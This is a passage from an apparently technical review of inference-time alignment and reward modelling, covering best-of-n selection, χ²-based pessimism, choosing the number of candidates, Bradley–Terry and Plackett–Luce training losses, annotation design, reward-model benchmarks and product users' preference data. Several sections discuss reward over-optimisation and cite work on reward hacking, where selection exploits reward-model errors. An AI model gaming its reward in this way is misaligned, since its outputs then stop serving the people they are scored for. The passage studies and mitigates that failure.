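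Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves the better guarantee. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ²-divergence, which squares the probability ratios and so punishes large increases more heavily. The resulting target is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta},\, 0\right\},$$

where β is again the strength of the penalty and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's weight therefore grows in a straight line with its score, and outputs below the cutoff get no weight.

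Suppose four equally likely outputs score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the method returns the top output 75% of the time and the second-best 25% of the time. In practice, it estimates the cutoff from the sampled scores, then accepts or rejects draws at random in proportion to their weights. Drawing more candidates brings the results closer to this fixed target and doesn't push them further towards the top score.

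Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single answer, with up to 8,192 candidates.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
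| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The clearest difference is with OASST, the smallest reward model, on GSM8K, where best-of-8,192 was worse than a single answer. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because the team picked the best β for that method but kept best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because the answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case.

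*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper, but the new analysis changes three assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | High average true reward | High win rate against the reference model |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared gap between score and true reward | How often it misorders two draws from the reference model, with a disagreement about a tie counted as half |
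| Distance from the reference model to the better model | Average probability ratio, equivalent to χ²-divergence | Probability left over after capping the ratio at a chosen value M |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Can fall short of the optimum | Optimal, apart from a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with very large n | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |

A low error on one measure doesn't guarantee a low error on the other. Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking or the output that best-of-n picks, but it can create a large squared error. Tiny random errors in the scores of nearly equal outputs hardly affect the squared error but can put many pairs in the wrong order. Sriraman and Block argue that pairwise error is the more natural measure, because developers usually train reward models on comparisons and have no true numerical reward to check them against.

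Whether the aim is a high average reward or a high win rate matters just as much. Suppose a few outputs have a true reward of 1 and all the rest are close to 0.1. If best-of-n misses those few but always returns an output from the top 1%, it loses most of the available reward, but its win rate drops by at most one percentage point.

Under the new assumptions, the shortfall in win rate has one term that shrinks with n and another that grows roughly as n times the pairwise error. The second term arises because selection can make errors up to n times as common. In the example with flawed outputs, the pairwise error is about 0.001, so the guarantee becomes useless at around 1,000 candidates, when 63% of the returned outputs are flawed. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method limited to drawing and scoring outputs can offer a substantially better guarantee than best-of-n with a well-chosen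 n.

Their remedy for large n is to draw n candidates, keep the top n/M by score, and return one of those at random. With M at 100 and 10,000 candidates, this means picking at random from the top 100. This approximates a draw from the top 1% of the reference model's outputs, and the approximation improves with more candidates. In the flawed-output example, a tenth of that top 1% is flawed, so the average quality settles at about 2.4, compared with zero for best-of-10,000.

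A developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the main method wherever this protection isn't needed. They also show that the χ² method can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate, but their assumptions cannot guarantee a high average reward.

The two sets of theorems are compatible. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average reward are equivalent, and both papers support best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Sriraman and Block's assumptions fit better for open-ended writing that people judge in pairs. Average reward is the better measure when the size of a success or failure matters, for instance when one very bad answer does more harm than many mediocre ones.

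### Choosing the number of candidates

The reward model's scores cannot be used to decide when to stop increasing n, because they keep rising. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, showed this using 512 responses from each of three small language models to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test prompts. When the OASST reward model selected the responses, its average score increased with n, but accuracy peaked and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same pattern with their GSM8K verifier.

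OASST is a small reward model from 2023, so these results don't mean that every selector fails within a few hundred candidates. Huang and colleagues' two largest reward models still improved GSM8K accuracy by about 12–13% when choosing among 8,192 candidates.

A developer who can check the true quality of many candidates can plot it against n. Schweisthal and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the developer has only a log of past prompts, each with one answer and a record of how well it did. Their method samples extra answers to each prompt to work out where the logged answer ranks. The rank determines the answer's weight, which is the ratio of its probability under best-of-n to its probability under a single draw. With 256 candidates, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of about 20, and one at the median gets almost none. The weighted average of the logged outcomes estimates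 how well best-of-n would have done.

Large values of n are hard to assess this way because a few answers carry nearly all the weight. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 logged answers weighted for best-of-256 provide about as much information as eight unweighted ones. The team therefore combined the weights with a model that predicts each answer's outcome, and used the logged outcomes to correct its predictions. In a synthetic test at n = 256, predictions alone were off by 0.37 on average, and the corrected estimate by 0.003. On GSM8K, weighting alone gave confidence intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the combined method's.

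The simplest rule is to choose the n with the highest estimate, but a noisy estimate can make a harmful n look good. A more cautious rule calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement for each n and picks the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it uses a single answer. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B and OASST, the cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than the simple one, and both did much better than always using 256 candidates.

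HedgeTune, the method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, needs true rewards for a sample of candidates, perhaps from a stronger but more expensive judge. It looks for the n at which the average true reward stops rising:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $r(u)$ is the true reward of an output at quantile $u$ of the scores. The bracket is positive only when $u$ is above $e^{-1/n}$, which is the 99th percentile for n = 100. At that point, drawing more candidates helps only if outputs above the 99th percentile are, on balance, better than the outputs just below.

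The method relies on a theorem that the average true reward either rises or falls steadily as n grows, or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but the train question is a counterexample, because accuracy there starts falling after two candidates and rising again after five. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if true quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls. Otherwise, the equation can have several solutions, one of which may be a low point, so it is safer to look at the whole curve.

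### Softening the selection

Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. This limits how far outputs can move from the reference model, however many candidates there are. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* finds, in theory and experiments, that the method reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

In a HedgeTune experiment, researchers generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and built an artificial reward model that was perfect except among the top-scoring responses, which it ranked in reverse order of quality. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates. A developer should probably expect a smaller gain, because a reversed ranking is an unusually neat error and the tuning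 used the true rewards.

They also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. In the runs where over-optimisation appeared, tuning the temperature achieved the peak reward and avoided the later decline. When a reward model disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting ignored it and returned an ordinary sample.

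A fixed amount of caution can be too much for one prompt and too little for another. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it according to how the scores are distributed near the top. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the method models the chance of scoring within $u$ of the maximum as $u^{1/\kappa}$ and estimates κ for each prompt. Under this model, 1% of outputs score above 0.9 when κ is 0.5, and about 32% do when κ is 2.

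Hsu and colleagues argue that an outlier is worth pursuing when high scores are rare, so their method then behaves more like ordinary best-of-n. When many outputs score near the maximum, choosing the highest score is more likely to pick up the reward model's mistakes, so the method moves towards the χ² rule. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of language and reward models. However, the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't show whether the high-scoring outputs are actually good.

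### Combining reward models and collecting new labels

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models. The selector can rank candidates by their average score or by a more cautious measure, such as the lowest score, which is high only if every model scores the candidate highly.

Averaging reward models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In the first example of this section, where quality and error had equal variance, the candidate chosen from 100 had an average quality of 1.8. Averaging five reward models would raise that to 2.3 if their errors were independent, but only to 2.0 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. An ensemble would do nothing about the flawed outputs in the second example if every member overrated them in the same way, which is a real risk for models trained on the same preferences. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can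 reduce over-optimisation, and cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

New human labels can correct a shared mistake if they cover the outputs that selection now favours. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning if developers split training into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain in true reward increases by $\beta d \ln k$. Going from one stage to four would add about $1.4\,\beta d$, and going from four to sixteen would add the same again. They did not test this estimate, and the formula must fail once the stages become very short. Retraining also would not reduce the loss from ordinary random error, because a new reward model trained in the same way would be just as noisy.

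## Training a reward model on annotators' choices

Each record of an annotator's choice contains the prompt, the candidate outputs shown and the one the annotator preferred. Training a reward model means finding a scoring rule that makes thousands of these choices likely, in the hope that the rule also works on outputs nobody has compared.

### From one choice to a loss

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If an annotator compares outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ for a prompt $x$, the chance of choosing $y_1$ is

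$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. To build the score $r$, developers normally take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to minimise the average loss

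$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen output and $y_l$ the rejected one.

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen output scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training on each record raises the chosen output's score relative to the other's, with a strength of one minus the predicted probability of that choice. A choice predicted at 98% therefore has almost no effect, while one predicted at 2% has a large effect. For the same reason, mistaken labels do the most damage on obvious pairs.

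Disagreement between annotators sets the scale of the scores. If 73% of annotators prefer B to A, the average loss is lowest when B scores one point higher. If all of them preferred B, training could keep lowering the loss by widening the gap without limit, and nobody could tell from the data how much better B is. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify from such noise-free choices. The same is true if nobody knows how the gap in reward affects the probability that annotators choose one output over the other.

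Training on comparisons uses only the gaps between scores for the same prompt, so it also leaves each prompt's zero point undetermined. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, the first isn't necessarily better. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which compares only answers to the same prompt. A rule that keeps every answer scoring above 2, whatever the prompt, depends on absolute scores, which the training data doesn't determine.

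A language model can also act as a reward model without a new final layer. This implicit reward model scores an output by $\beta \ln(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which measures how much more likely training has made that output. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a reward model that has a separate scoring layer, training both kinds on the same preferences and starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The version with a separate layer was usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated test answers. The implicit version depends more on the exact tokens, so raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of another that means the same. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the implicit version did as well or better.

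### How annotators record a choice

Few developers publish both their human preference data and how they collected it. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best open examples. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of answers and marked one as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not mark them as tied.

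The team then averaged the three most similar marks for each pair and rounded the result. It dropped 10% of the tasks because those three marks were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero, as it does when two annotators slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second. This left 7,118 pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of that rise is automatic, because the team removed the pairs on which people disagreed.

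Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs labeled only "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strong each preference was. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested two ways of keeping that information. One requires the gap between the two responses' scores to exceed a margin of one, two or three points, depending on the strength of the preference. The other multiplies the ordinary loss by one, two or three, as if the pair appeared that many times in the data. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 91.5% with either the ordinary loss or the margin, and 92.7% with the multiplied loss.

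The same annotators had also rated each answer separately for helpfulness. They still preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, so the comparisons recorded differences that the ratings missed. But ratings provide a common zero point, and a model trained first on the ratings and then on the choices reached 93.7%.

### One pick among several

An annotator who sees four candidates and picks one has made a choice that Bradley–Terry doesn't cover. The Plackett–Luce model extends it. The chance of picking candidate $i$ from K candidates is

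$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

With rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the numerators are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1. The first candidate's chance of being picked is 7.39/12.11, or 61%. If the annotator picks it, the loss is −ln 0.61, or 0.49.

Most training code takes pairs as input, so a developer might instead record that the first candidate beat each of the other three. The gaps are 1, 2 and 2, and the losses are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.13, which add up to 0.57. The total is different because this method treats one decision as three independent ones.

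The split version still leads to the right rewards if Plackett–Luce holds. In the example, the annotator picks the first candidate 61% of the time and the second 22%. When one of those two wins, it is the first 73% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a gap of one. The other candidates don't affect this ratio, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, base their algorithms on this property.

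People don't always choose as Plackett–Luce predicts, and near-copies are the standard counterexample. Suppose an annotator likes answers A and B to the train question equally. Plackett–Luce gives B a 50% chance when the screen shows one of each, but only 33% when it shows A twice and B once. An annotator would probably treat the two copies as one option and still pick B about half the time. A appears at least twice in 52% of sets of four samples for that question, so it makes sense to merge duplicates before annotators see them.

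### What pairs, picks and rankings teach

In a full ranking, the annotator picks the best of K candidates, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these picks. Ranking four candidates determines all six pairwise comparisons, whereas picking only the best determines three and leaves the other candidates unordered.

The table shows how precisely each kind of label determines the rewards, assuming that the candidates are about equally good and that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model. Counting the comparisons in a label would overstate its information, because many of them follow from the others. If one kind of label carries twice as much information as another, half as many labels are needed for the same precision.

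| Label | Comparisons settled | Information (one pair = 1) | Information per output read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| One pick from 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| One pick from 9 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Ranking of 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 1.37 |

A single pick provides at most twice as much information as a pick from two candidates, however many candidates the annotator sees. Each candidate wins less often when there are more of them, which cancels most of the benefit of comparing more at once. Saha and Gopalan prove a general result of this kind for finding a nearly best item in a fixed collection. If annotators label only the winner, the number of labels needed is of the same order whether they see two items at a time or many. If they rank their top m instead, the number falls by a factor of about m.

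If annotators spend most of their time reading, ranking all nine candidates is a much better use of that time than picking one. The table leaves out the effort of sorting, which grows with the number of candidates. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites a recommendation that people compare no more than seven options.

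For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. An output ranked among nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the weights on it up to eight times. The pairs from one ranking also repeat much of the same information.

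The team solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses. The network then scores each output once per pass instead of once for every pair it appears in, so training also takes much less compute. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably.

For years most developers trained reward models for only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a second pass sometimes helps. It lists the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of them were trained for two passes.

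InstructGPT's reward model predicted its labellers' choices 72% of the time, and 70% for labellers whose choices it had not trained on. Two labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so if labellers are interchangeable, even a perfect reward model would match a single label between 73% of the time, if a few pairs caused most of the disagreement, and 84%, if all pairs were equally hard.

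### Whether to split a ranking into pairs

InstructGPT's loss still treated the pairs from a ranking as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues compared this with fitting the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output, and proved that both methods converge to the true weights as the data grow. With enough data, the whole-ranking method has the smaller error. It also had the smaller error in simulations with up to 500 rankings and three features, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine outputs than for rankings of four.

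Splitting rankings into pairs loses little precision when the candidates are about equally good. A calculation under Plackett–Luce shows that splitting then requires about 6% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same precision. This is a small drawback given that splitting allows the use of ordinary pairwise code. However, the theory treats the reward model's features as fixed, whereas a real reward model learns them.

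Wang, Liu and Jin doubt part of the benefit of larger comparisons. Under Plackett–Luce, the results for pairs that share no candidate are independent of each other. Their algorithm uses this by showing an annotator many copies each of outputs A and B, so that one ranking of K items counts as K/2 separate comparisons of A with B. But an annotator who misreads A will misread every copy of it. They point out that no real person would judge each pair of copies afresh, so the gain "might be an artifact" of the model.

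Rankings of different outputs have a milder version of this problem. If a labeller who favours bullet points ranks nine outputs, all 36 resulting pairs will contain that bias. The ranking may therefore provide less information than the table suggests, while having different people judge separate pairs averages out some of their biases.

### Which candidates to show

A reward model's errors are smallest for the kinds of differences that annotators have judged. Zhu and colleagues bound the error for rewards that are a weighted sum of features, and their bound depends on how much the two outputs in each pair differed on each feature. If every pair contained two equally polite answers, the model could learn nothing about politeness from the annotators' choices and might give it almost any weight.

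This is one reason to show annotators samples from the model that the reward model will later judge. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from its current supervised model, with some from versions already trained by reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on outputs from other sources may learn differences that never appear in the current model's outputs.

Even when the training samples come from the right model, they include few outputs like those that best-of-n returns. Suppose annotators compare 10,000 random pairs. About 200 of the 20,000 outputs are in the top 1% for their prompt, and on average only one pair has two such outputs. Best-of-100 returns an output from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time, often after choosing between several of them. The reward model must make these choices using what it learned from ordinary outputs, and a rule such as "longer is better" may no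 longer hold among the top outputs.

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible outputs and prove that always choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the data contain. With a rule that first lowers the scores of rarely compared outputs, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

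Annotators could instead see only the outputs that the current reward model ranks highest. This tests the model on the kind of outputs best-of-n selects, so people can catch the ones it overrates. But they never see the ones it underrates, so those mistakes remain. The training pairs also become more alike. If the preselected answers are all fluent and on topic, comparisons between them don't show that fluency and relevance matter, and a new reward model trained only on those comparisons may give high scores to answers that lack both. Mixing preselected outputs with random samples avoids much of these problems, as does keeping the older comparisons in the training set.

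A comparison's usefulness also depends on how close the two outputs are in quality. Under Bradley–Terry, a comparison between equally good outputs gives 14 times as much information about the gap between them as one between outputs four points apart, where annotators choose the better one 98% of the time. But close pairs produce noisy labels. The HelpSteer2 team removed near-ties, while Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence human labels made their reward model worse, possibly because it left less training data.

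Annotators' comparisons are most useful when the reward model cannot already predict them. Wang, Liu and Jin describe a method that retains all the reward functions that fit the choices made so far. For each new output, it checks whether those functions roughly agree on how much better or worse the output is than a fixed reference, and consults an annotator only if they don't. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how many outputs need scores.

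### Pairs labelled by a reward model

Human labels are expensive, so some teams let an existing reward model label extra pairs. The obvious method is to sample two outputs and mark the higher-scoring one as the winner, but many random pairs are close and the label is often wrong. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, chose pairs that are easier to label correctly:

1. Train a base preference model on human choices.
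2. Sample N outputs for each new prompt, usually 64.
3. Use the base model to find the best and the worst of them, and record that the best beat the worst.
4. Train a new reward model on an equal mixture of human pairs and these artificial ones.

They prove that as N grows, the label on such a pair is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, if the base model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε. This condition rules out the most dangerous case, in which the base model is accurate on nearly all outputs but badly wrong about a few it ranks at the top.

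The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 11 billion parameters and half of the available human labels. The last column shows how often the reward model's pick from 64 summaries beat a single summary. A separate preference model, trained on human choices that the researchers had held out, made these comparisons.

| Artificial pairs added | Accuracy on human pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
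|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random outputs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best of 64 against a random output | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best of 64 against the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Best-against-worst pairs improved both measures, while random pairs didn't help. Across the experiments, adding best-against-worst pairs helped about as much as, or more than, adding the same number of human-labelled pairs. The win rates come from automatic judges, but they improved under both the separate preference model and GPT-4.

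Training a reward model on its own choices adds no new evidence about what people want, so something else must explain the gains. The base model compared two outputs directly, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each separately, and the new reward model gained some of that accuracy. The artificial pairs also came from the model in use, which was orders of magnitude more likely to produce them than the outputs in the human dataset. Training on these pairs therefore extended human judgements to outputs that the reward model would have to score.

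This method can also carry over the base model's mistakes. If the base model overrates long answers, the best of 64 will tend to be long and the worst short, and each new pair will reinforce the error. Pace and colleagues looked for signs that larger values of N were exploiting the base model's errors and found none for N up to 64. Gains were smaller where the base model was less accurate.

Keeping only the artificial pairs that the base model was most confident about improved the results further, the opposite of what Stiennon and colleagues saw when filtering human labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that a person's label on a close pair still reflects real preferences, while a model's label on such a pair is mostly the model's own error. It is therefore reasonable to have people label the close pairs and the model label the distant ones.

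### Testing a reward model by what it selects

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the chosen output the higher score. Lambert calls this "a proxy for a proxy", because developers care about the outputs that the reward model helps produce. In West-of-N, for example, adding training pairs of a best and a random output lowered accuracy on human pairs by 1.4 points but raised the best-of-64 win rate by 1.8. Repeating the whole procedure also lowered accuracy on human pairs while further improving the outputs chosen by best-of-n.

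The two measures are related, but best-of-n is far more demanding. The table shows how often the reward model would put the right candidate first if the other candidates were all equally wrong and the model's errors followed the Plackett–Luce formula.

| Accuracy on pairs | Among 4 candidates | Among 16 | Among 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 21% | 6% |
| 95% | 86% | 56% | 23% |
| 99% | 97% | 87% | 61% |

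Two reward models with accuracies of 95% and 99% on pairs of answers differ in accuracy by 38 percentage points when they must find the one right answer among 64.

Benchmarks have moved towards this harder test. *RMB* (2024) reports that a reward model's score on best-of-n choices generally predicts how well it improves language models more accurately than its score on pairs does. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most written by real users and not previously published. In five of its six categories, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best one at publication averaged 84%, but scored only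 66% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results. On seven other benchmarks, they had 113 reward models each choose among the same 16 candidates per prompt, all generated by the open language model Tulu 3 8B SFT. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with average performance after selection. A high correlation is easier to get when the reward models range from poor to excellent, as these did, so the figure is less useful for choosing between two good reward models. Most of the seven benchmarks also have answers that a program can check, so the result may not extend to open-ended writing.

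An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also found that reward models with higher scores gave larger best-of-n gains on mathematics and code. The evidence is weaker for tasks whose answers are harder to check. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on counselling conversations, using best-of-16, but it scores the chosen replies automatically for textual similarity, which is a poor measure of whether a reply would help anyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-n results, though the correlation for two rival benchmarks was just 0.09. Before rounding, these figures are 9/35 and 3/35, which suggests that only six reward models were tested, since a test of six would produce multiples of 1/35. With so few models, a correlation of 0.26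 could easily be chance.

Benchmark scores are a poorer guide to reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before judging. Their accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the trained language model, compared with 0.95 for a score that also required the reasons to be sound. The accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate with quality.

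Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning against 17 reward models. Very low scores on RewardBench 2 predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from about 50% to 69% produced similarly good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different model than the one being trained, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. Those mismatched reward models still worked well for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, they therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the published reward model.

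## Using the choices of product users

Developers pay annotators to compare outputs. People using a chatbot, an image generator or a coding tool also choose among outputs while doing their own tasks. These choices are plentiful, cost little to collect and concern real tasks, but they are harder to interpret than annotators' labels. Companies often don't disclose whether they train on users' choices.

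### Where users choose, and what companies record

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to one message and asks which the user prefers. *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, quotes the line "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better" from this screen. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* quotes different wording, which tells users they are giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company uses side-by-side preferences to help decide whether to release an updated model.

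OpenAI has also trained at least one component on users' preferences. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained this router continuously on signals including when users switched models, "preference rates for responses", and measured correctness.

It is less clear whether individual choices also train the reward models behind ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. Even after they opt out, it may train on any conversation they give feedback on. The page lists thumbs ratings as an example of feedback but doesn't mention choices between answers. It also covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can attempt a task several times so that the user can keep one patch. OpenAI may train on Codex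 tasks, but the page doesn't specify whether this includes the user's choice of patch.

Google is more specific about what it records. Its AI Studio, a site for trying out Gemini models, sometimes asks users to vote between two responses, and a mode called Build Arena does the same for generated apps. According to Google's *Feedback* policy, the company records the prompt, all the options shown, the vote and details such as the model's settings. It uses this feedback to develop its products and "machine learning technologies", a phrase broad enough to include training a reward model. The rejected options matter because the Plackett–Luce loss compares the chosen output with them.

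Midjourney, an image generator, typically returns a grid of four images, and the user can pick one to enlarge or vary. It also asks users to rank separate pairs of images, and uses these rankings to tailor images to each person's taste. This feature initially required at least 200 ratings or likes, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. When Midjourney later asked users for rankings, it told them that their choices would help calibrate its personalisation systems. Those statements cover the ranked pairs, so it is unclear from them whether picking an image from a grid also contributes to training. The researchers behind Pick-a-Pic, a 2023 web app, published users' choices between pairs of images and trained a scoring model on them.

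Public arenas exist mainly to compare models. On Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, a user sees answers from two anonymous models, votes, and then learns their names. Arena ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Users can also compare two models they have picked by name. Those votes don't affect the ranking, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, the company still collects them for research. The company also shares conversation data with model developers, after removing details that could identify the user.

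Arena allows developers to use this material for more than evaluation. Under its *Terms of Use Agreement*, updated in 2026, both Arena and the companies that supply the models may use people's content to develop and improve their products. Under an earlier policy, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, offered developers "who wish to improve their models" early access to data. It isn't clear from these documents which models, if any, have been trained on the votes.

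*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a VS Code extension that shows programmers two completions, one above the other, as they write code. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, and each acceptance counts as a vote. The extension records which model was on top, how long each model took and what type of file the user was editing. It also collects the code for research unless the user opts out. The stated purpose is evaluation and research, not training a product.

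A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer without comparing it to another. If 90% of users approve of an answer to an easy question and 40% approve of an answer to a hard one, the difference may reflect the questions more than the quality of the answers. A choice between two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. Ratings can also expose a lot of text to the company. Anthropic, for example, stores the entire related conversation when a user rates one of Claude's replies.

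Companies can also train on conversations that contain no rating or choice. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers and found that the developers appeared to train on users' chats by default.

### What users can add

Products could collect a very large number of comparisons from their users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand of them made one choice a week, OpenAI would collect 500,000 comparisons weekly. By contrast, InstructGPT's labellers ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts in total. Arena had collected over 3 million votes by May 2025, according to LMArena. In *Arena owns model feedback loop*, the investment research firm Sacra puts the total at 82 million by June 2026 and reports that the votes also help train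 Arena's model router.

Users also bring tasks that a benchmark designer might not think of. Copilot Arena's users wrote in 103 programming languages, and only 18% of their work resembled the algorithm puzzles common in coding benchmarks. Chi and colleagues ranked ten models by users' votes. This ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the coding section of Chatbot Arena but at most 0.10 with the fixed benchmarks they tested. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the low correlations suggest that the benchmarks did not measure something these programmers cared about.

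The type of task had a particularly large effect on win rates. Chi and colleagues found large changes in 28 of the 90 entries in their table of model matchups when they compared algorithm problems with interface and server code, but in only six when they compared Python with other languages.

A user also has a personal stake in the answer. A programmer who accepts a completion has to work with it afterwards, and knows details of the project that an outside annotator would have to guess. Some interfaces help users judge better. *BigCodeArena* (2025) lets users run both programs, try their features and edit the code before voting. A choice made after running a program is better evidence than one based on how the code looks.

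### Why a choice is not an annotator's label

Unlike annotators, who get instructions and are supposed to read every option, users can pick whichever answer appears first and move on. In Copilot Arena, users chose the top completion 86% of the time, even though the program ordered the models randomly.

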